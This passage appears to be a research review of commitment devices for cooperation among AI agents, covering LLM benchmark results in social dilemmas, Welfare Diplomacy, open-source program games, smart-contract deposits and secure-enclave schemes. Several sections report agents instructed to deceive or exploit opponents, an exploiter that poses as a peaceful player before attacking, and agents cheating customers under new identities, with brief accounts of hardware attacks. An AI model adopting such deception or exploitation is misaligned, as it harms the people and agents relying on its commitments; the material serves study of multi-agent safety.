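Voting makes up for some of the bad proposals, because a group needs only one good proposal. If two players each had an 80 percent chance of writing one, and their mistakes were independent, at least one proposal would be good 96 percent of the time. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval between 70 and 90 percent of the time.

Models signed winning contracts more reliably than they delegated to winning mediators. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Most of the difference between the average scores for mediation and contracts arose because GPT-4o and Qwen did not delegate consistently.

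Contracts did not benefit all the models equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 across the four games, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though this figure varied widely between the three repeats. Requiring every player to sign a contract does not protect a player who misjudges it. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice to models that occasionally defect.

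### Selecting the better-scoring models

People who use AI agents can switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with a population that began with equal shares of the six models. In each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grew if it scored above average against the current population, and shrank otherwise. At the rate they chose, if one model consistently earned 0.1 more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's would grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 100 steps.

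| | Average with equal shares | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removed the models that still cooperated when there was no device, and those that failed to cooperate or use the device properly when there was one. A good early score could be misleading, because it might depend on weak opponents that later disappeared. Under contracts in the public goods game, for example, Qwen started with the second-highest payoff and ended with the second-lowest. The simulation does not cover reputation, where a model's payoff depends on the whole population, not just its current opponents.

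No model learned during this process, since only the shares changed. The near-perfect scores therefore show that cooperative behaviour beat the alternatives these six models happened to produce. An agent designed to exploit a contract or a repeated partner might do better, and Tewolde and colleagues leave tests with purpose-built agents to future research.

### How much the comparison can show

Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that three repeats per combination are too few to show much about how one model plays against another. The averages for each device are more reliable because they pool many more games. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings of individual models will become outdated sooner than the comparison between devices.

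The games are also small and famous. The prompts left out their names and labelled the actions A0 and A1, but this didn't always disguise them. In a response that Tewolde and colleagues reproduce, Gemini immediately identifies a classic prisoner's dilemma from the payoffs. A model that identifies a textbook game may draw on the standard solution, which would help less in a real negotiation with unclear options and payoffs.

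Enforcement was also perfect. The software carried out every mediator's plan and made every payment, so nobody could break an agreement, dispute what it meant or hide an action. The agents were told to maximise points, which makes the results hard to apply to agents with broader instructions. This instruction makes it easier to test whether a device works for selfish players, but the agents may have defected so often without a device partly because they were following the prompt.

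### Commitments by one player and bans on actions

Tewolde and colleagues left out cheap talk, a leader who commits first, and a third party who only recommends actions. They argue that none of these well-known devices can resolve the dilemmas, because defection remains the dominant action under all three. This is correct for the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, but a leader can resolve the trust game, where only the owner has a dominant action. If the owner visibly gave up the option of keeping everything, the investor would get 10 by investing and 6 by holding back, so the investor would invest and each would get 10 instead of 4.

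Because *CoopEval* excludes cheap talk, it also does not test whether models keep unenforced promises. Its models could not ban their own actions either. Tewolde and colleagues name disarmament as a natural extension of their benchmark, and one of their games suits it well.

In the traveler's dilemma, suppose one seller permanently gives up the prices 3 and 4, and the other then does the same. If both now charge 5, neither wants to switch, because charging 2 would yield only 4. The second seller has a good reason to follow, because if it kept all its prices and stopped the process, the first seller would charge 2 and both would get the original payoff of 2. The price of 2 plays the same role as Painful in the Extended Prisoner's Dilemma. The first seller also risks nothing by starting, since it gets 2 even if the other refuses to follow.

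Once both sellers have given up the prices 3 and 4, the game is a stag hunt, in which both charging 2 is still an equilibrium. An experiment could therefore test separately whether models give up the right prices and whether they then coordinate on charging 5.

### Disbanding armies in Welfare Diplomacy

Among these experiments, Welfare Diplomacy is the closest to disarmament. Players in this game earn more points by disbanding military units but can rebuild them later. Mukobi and colleagues had language models play it in 2023. Players could exchange private messages, but these were not binding.

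In the main tests, seven copies of the same model played for ten game years. Mukobi and colleagues scored each group by the geometric mean of its players' average points per year. This measure rewards groups in which everyone does well, and it falls to 0 if any player earns nothing. GPT-4 scored highest. Both it and Claude 2 did better than players who moved at random, but several other models did not.

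To test whether this peace was stable, Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that at first played like GPT-4. After three years, or once the other players had ten or fewer units in total, it switched to a program trained by reinforcement learning to conquer territory. When it held more than ten supply centres, or only two years remained, it went back to playing like GPT-4, disbanded its units and collected points.

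A single exploiter profited at the others' expense. With two exploiters, the less successful one gained less than a single exploiter did, because the two had to share the captured territory. When all seven players used the exploiting strategy, they did worse than seven ordinary GPT-4 players. Choosing between the two strategies thus resembles a social dilemma.

The models left supply centres undefended and kept disbanding units while their neighbours behaved aggressively. They also failed to organise a joint response, and still attributed peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it had begun attacking. Deng and Conitzer's plans and the equilibria that Mukobi and colleagues constructed for this game all depend on players being ready to punish a cheat, but these models were not ready to do so.

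The evidence comes from only five games for each model and one for each choice of exploiters. It shows how readily models trusted others, not whether they kept their own promises, because a separate program controlled the exploiter's attacks. The excessive trust may also be specific to older models. In *CoopEval*, most models defected unless a device gave them a reason to cooperate, but its games and prompts were too different to show whether models have generally become less trusting.

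### Models that read each other's programs

Language models can also read and write code, so they can play games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates.

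The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the programs had uninformative titles and 84 percent when every name in the code was a random string, so it did not depend much on helpful labels. Other models improved a lot when they reasoned step by step. GPT-4o mini's accuracy, for example, rose from 49 to 80 percent on the original programs. Models were less accurate when a program made random choices.

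This test covers only part of what a player needs to know. A program that always cooperates and one that punishes defection would both cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, so "yes" is the right answer for both. But a selfish player should defect against the first and cooperate with the second.

In the main experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and for a coin-collecting game. In the coin game, a player gains 1 for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that player's colour. Each program received the other's source code and played for ten rounds. The agents then saw each other's code and the results, and rewrote their programs. Each run had ten such matches, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran every pairing ten times.

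Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. All three types generally did best against the honest agents, but the exploitation was moderate, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The honest agents defended themselves mostly by writing code to counter the other program's tactics.

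In a simulation of selection among the three types, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either honest or deceptive agents.

It is unclear how much of this cooperation came from reading code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and increasingly relied on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move. These strategies require repeated play but not access to the other player's code. To isolate the effect of transparency, an experiment would have to let programs read each other's code and play only once, or compare these agents with others that could not see any code.

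Lin and colleagues independently developed a related method, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites one program to respond better to another. After each attempt, the model receives the score and the results of automatic checks that the code runs correctly. They report success in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. A game like the prisoner's dilemma would be a harder test, because the best reply to a program that always cooperates is to exploit it.

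## Commitment devices in use

In most of the experiments, the software that ran the game also enforced the agreements. Agents that belong to different people have no such enforcer. A court may hold an agent's owner liable, but *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nobody can sue the agent itself. Developers have therefore looked for technical ways to bind agents, mainly programs on public blockchains and sealed computer hardware.

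### Deposits in smart contracts

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep and check together, so no single owner can change it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and keeps following its code even if the person who deployed it changes their mind. Anyone can read the code, so other agents can observe the commitment.

An agent that hires another to do a computation can send the payment to a smart contract, which releases the money when the second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished. An agent can also restrict its own spending by moving its money into a contract with a daily limit that can't be changed. The agent then can't exceed the limit with that money, whatever its owner later tells it to do.

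In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that each agent locks up a deposit D, and the contract destroys the deposit of any agent that defects.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − D |
| Row defects | 4 − D, 0 | 1 − D, 1 − D |

An agent that defects gains 1 but loses its deposit, D. If D is more than 1, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. With a deposit of 1.5, a lone defector gets 2.5 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. Agents that cooperate get their deposits back and lose only the use of the money in the meantime.

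The contract should take effect only once both deposits have arrived, and otherwise return the money, because Column could exploit Row if the contract bound Row alone. With the refund, an agent risks nothing by depositing first, though it is still an equilibrium for neither to deposit.

The contract must also detect who defected. It can check payments on its own blockchain, but someone has to report most other actions. If it detects only half of defections, the deposit D must be more than 2. False reports raise the required deposit and make some cooperators lose theirs. If the contract punishes 90 percent of defectors and 10 percent of cooperators, defecting raises the expected penalty by 0.8D, so D must exceed 1.25, and cooperators lose more than 0.125 on average.

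Deposits can also help with the last-round problem when players repeat a game a known number of times. If the contract holds the deposits until the end and destroys the deposit of any player who was the first to defect, a deposit above 1 ensures that nobody gains by defecting, even in the last round. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) studies a version in which players decide every round whether to pay a deposit, and all payments at the end must come from their own deposits.

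### What trading on blockchains shows

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that research on cooperative AI too readily assumes agents can make binding commitments. Its evidence comes from blockchain trading, where automated traders already use commitment devices with a lot of money at stake.

On a public blockchain, a block producer assembles each batch of transactions and decides their order. Suppose an agent offers to buy a token for up to $105 when the market price is $100. The producer can see this offer and buy first, which pushes up the price. The agent then pays close to $105, and the producer sells at a profit. Traders call this frontrunning. Every contract has run as written, but the producer has taken most of what the agent hoped to gain.

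Sun and colleagues expect similar behaviour wherever AI agents rely on a mediator or a shared signal. In one example, a traffic signal tells two cars how to cross a junction. A car told to proceed with caution while the other stops can gain 1 by speeding, so a deposit above 1 would deter this. A car could also bribe the operator, because it expects about 4.3 under a fair random signal but gets 7 if it always goes fast while the other stops. One signal isn't enough to prove that the operator cheated, because a fair signal would give the same instruction a third of the time.

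A fixed penalty also fails when the gain from cheating is occasionally very large. A deposit of 1.5 deters an agent that could gain 1, but not one that could gain 10. Sun and colleagues cite an incident in April 2023 in which someone exploited such a gap between penalty and gain, causing a loss of $20 million. Cryptographic proofs could guarantee in advance that an agent runs the promised program, but in 2023 they made even small neural networks 10 to 20 times slower, so most systems relied on monitoring and penalties.

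The trading evidence shows that people and their bots exploit weaknesses in commitment devices when doing so is profitable, but not how often AI agents would learn to do this in other settings.

Smart contracts can also be undone. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and took more than four million units of Ethereum's currency, then worth about $60 million. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes how Ethereum changed its code to undo the damage and split into two blockchains. The contract was binding only as long as enough people agreed to keep running the same blockchain, much as Myerson says of courts and officials.

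### Enforcing threats

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a way for a player to delete some of their own future actions. This is similar to disarmament but more selective, because a contract can delete an action after one move by the other player and keep it after a different move. This makes contracts a good tool for threats.

Suppose Column has a coin, and Row threatens to blow up the world unless Column hands it over. Column can safely keep the coin, because Row would not want to carry out the threat. But if Row first deploys a contract that leaves Row no option except blowing up the world when Column keeps the coin, Column will hand it over. Ransomware is a real example of an automated threat, since the program keeps a victim's files locked unless the victim pays.

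Because the attacker commits first, like a Stackelberg leader, researchers call this use of contracts a Stackelberg attack. An attack can also turn someone else's contract against its users. Consider a contract for selling a digital file:

1. The seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, and both sides lock up a deposit.
2. The seller submits a file, and the buyer accepts or disputes it.
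3. If there is a dispute, the contract compares the file with the fingerprint. A buyer who disputed a genuine file still pays the price and also loses the deposit.

Suppose the price is 10, the file is worth 15 to the buyer, and the deposit is 3. The buyer gains 5 from an honest sale. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows that a seller who commits first can threaten to send a worthless file unless the buyer commits to disputing the genuine one. The buyer gets 15 − 10 − 3 = 2 by complying and 0 by refusing, so the buyer complies and loses the deposit.

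The seller receives 10 either way, so this attack assumes a seller who likes to harm others when he loses nothing by it. It also works only if the buyer can make commitments, because the seller must see a binding promise to dispute before sending the file. The power to commit therefore makes the buyer easier to exploit. A second contract design avoids the problem by sending disputes to an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes. The seller could then lose the price and a deposit in a false dispute, so he has no reason to provoke one.

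Other attacks do benefit the attacker. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) gives an example in which several vendors compete for one buyer. The first vendor commits to charging 0 if any rival commits to a price other than 1. If the rivals all commit to 1, the first vendor charges 0 to a buyer who commits to buying from it and making a side payment of 1. The rivals can't profitably compete with a price of 0, so they comply, and so does the buyer. The first vendor collects 1 in a market where competition might have driven the price to almost nothing.

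Sometimes the attacker's victims are outside the group that has to comply. Landis and Schwartzbach describe a contract that would let one Ethereum user get a transaction processed almost for free and make the other users enter a lottery for the remaining space. Under certain conditions, all the users would gain and the miners, who collect the fees, would lose.

These attacks are mathematical results about rational agents, and *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (2024) describes the earlier ones as theoretical. They still matter to contract designers, because a contract that is safe on its own may be unsafe once its users can deploy contracts too. A computer can quickly check for such attacks when there are two players who can see every move, but in general the check is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems in disarmament.

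### Agents in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a computer's processor, is meant to assure others that the code they have read controls an agent's actions. It keeps the program's data hidden from the machine's operator. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran the code the customer wanted (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

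*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to sell secret ideas using sealed hardware. An inventor must normally describe an idea before an investor will pay for it, but the investor can then use the idea without paying. In this scheme, each side sends an AI agent into the sealed environment. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes everything.

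Suppose the idea is worth 0.8 with the investor's help but only 0.4 to the inventor alone. Without protection, the inventor keeps it secret and the investor gets nothing. In the sealed environment, the agents split the extra 0.4 equally, so the inventor gets 0.6 and the investor 0.2.

This arrangement relies on a promise to forget. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that people can't prove they have forgotten something, and that ordinary software could keep a hidden copy. Sealed hardware could run a program once and then erase its secrets. In the earlier territorial dispute, an inspector program running on such hardware could report only whether Column's army was strong, and forget the weak point in its defences.

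*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to control what an agent does in the outside world. The agent runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which holds whatever the contract protects. Before each action, the agent must submit a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract, and the Airlock blocks the action if the proof fails. In their example, a travel agency's agent has a budget of €2,000, may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send a family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock pays the agency €300 once the agent proves that it has booked the trip and obtained the visa.

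A deposit punishes a violation after it happens, whereas the Airlock prevents it. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the Airlock works even if the agent is malicious, provided that it isolates the agent and the contract describes the agent's tools correctly. Their proof so far covers one agent under one contract.

### How sealed hardware fails

All these schemes depend on the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly broken its security. An attack called TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, uses a small device between a memory chip and its slot. According to SecurityWeek, the attack can extract the keys that sign attestations. Schneier describes it as cheap, simple and effective against the latest protections from all three major chipmakers, though the attacker also needs deep access to the machine's operating system.

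Other attacks need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in AMD processors that let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time. AMD has released firmware updates. Even a genuine attestation may mislead a client, because it covers the software but not the machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes how an attacker can show a client a legitimate server while diverting the client's data to a compromised one.

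An attacker might also break a promise to forget by restoring the deleted data, without ever decrypting it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports an attack that feeds old encrypted data back into the sealed environment.

Stephenson and colleagues allow for some of these failures by limiting the value of the secret. Suppose every machine involved in a breach has a 50 percent chance of leaving evidence, and each operator pays a penalty C if any evidence appears. A single machine can safely protect a secret worth up to C. If three operators would have to collude and share the proceeds, the limit rises to 21C. But this calculation assumes that breaches can leave evidence, and the AMD attack could give the host access without the victim noticing.

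Who runs the machine therefore matters. If Row's agent runs on Row's own server, Row has the access and the motive to tamper with it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes an attack that requires less than $1,000 of equipment. The people who discovered the attack recommended against letting just anyone add a trusted machine to a network. A neutral host would be safer, but both players would then have to trust it.

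### Removing an action for good

Disarmament requires permanent deletions, which existing devices can provide only within limits.

| Device | What it can remove permanently | How the owner might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Smart contract that nobody can change | Some uses of the money it holds | Use other money |
| Destroyed cryptographic key | Control of one account | Keep a secret copy of the key |
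| Sealed agent without a certain tool | That agent's use of the tool | Run another copy of the agent elsewhere |
| Deposit | Nothing, but it makes the action expensive | Act through an account the contract doesn't watch |

Suppose Row locks up a deposit of 1.5, cooperates through the account that the contract watches, and defects through a second account. If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 and its deposit back, while Column gets 0. The same problem arises if Row deletes Defect from one copy of its agent and sends another copy to play.

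A promise is harder to evade if it concerns a resource that the action requires. If only one key can operate a machine, destroying that key prevents every copy of the agent from operating it. But an inspector can't confirm that nobody has copied the key in the way they could confirm that a missile is gone. Row would have to show that the key had never left sealed hardware, which again depends on the hardware being secure.

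Reputation has a similar weakness. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can cheat its customers and start again with a damaged reputation or a new identity. Suppose its current reputation is worth 100 in future business, it could steal 50, and a fresh start would be worth 60 after all costs. It would then get 110 by cheating and 100 by staying honest, so a deposit would have to be more than 10 to deter it. A better reputation brings in more business, which gives the agent more to steal. Gatta and colleagues note that larger deposits reduce this temptation but make honest work more expensive.

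Verified identities would make second accounts less useful, but Sun and colleagues consider verification impractical for software agents, which can create fake accounts more easily than people can. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends commitment devices, persistent identities, human approval before irreversible transactions, and a cancellation period for high-value commitments. A cancellation period protects an agent tricked into a bad contract. It also means that a player who gives up an action in return for the other player's promise should first wait for the period to end.
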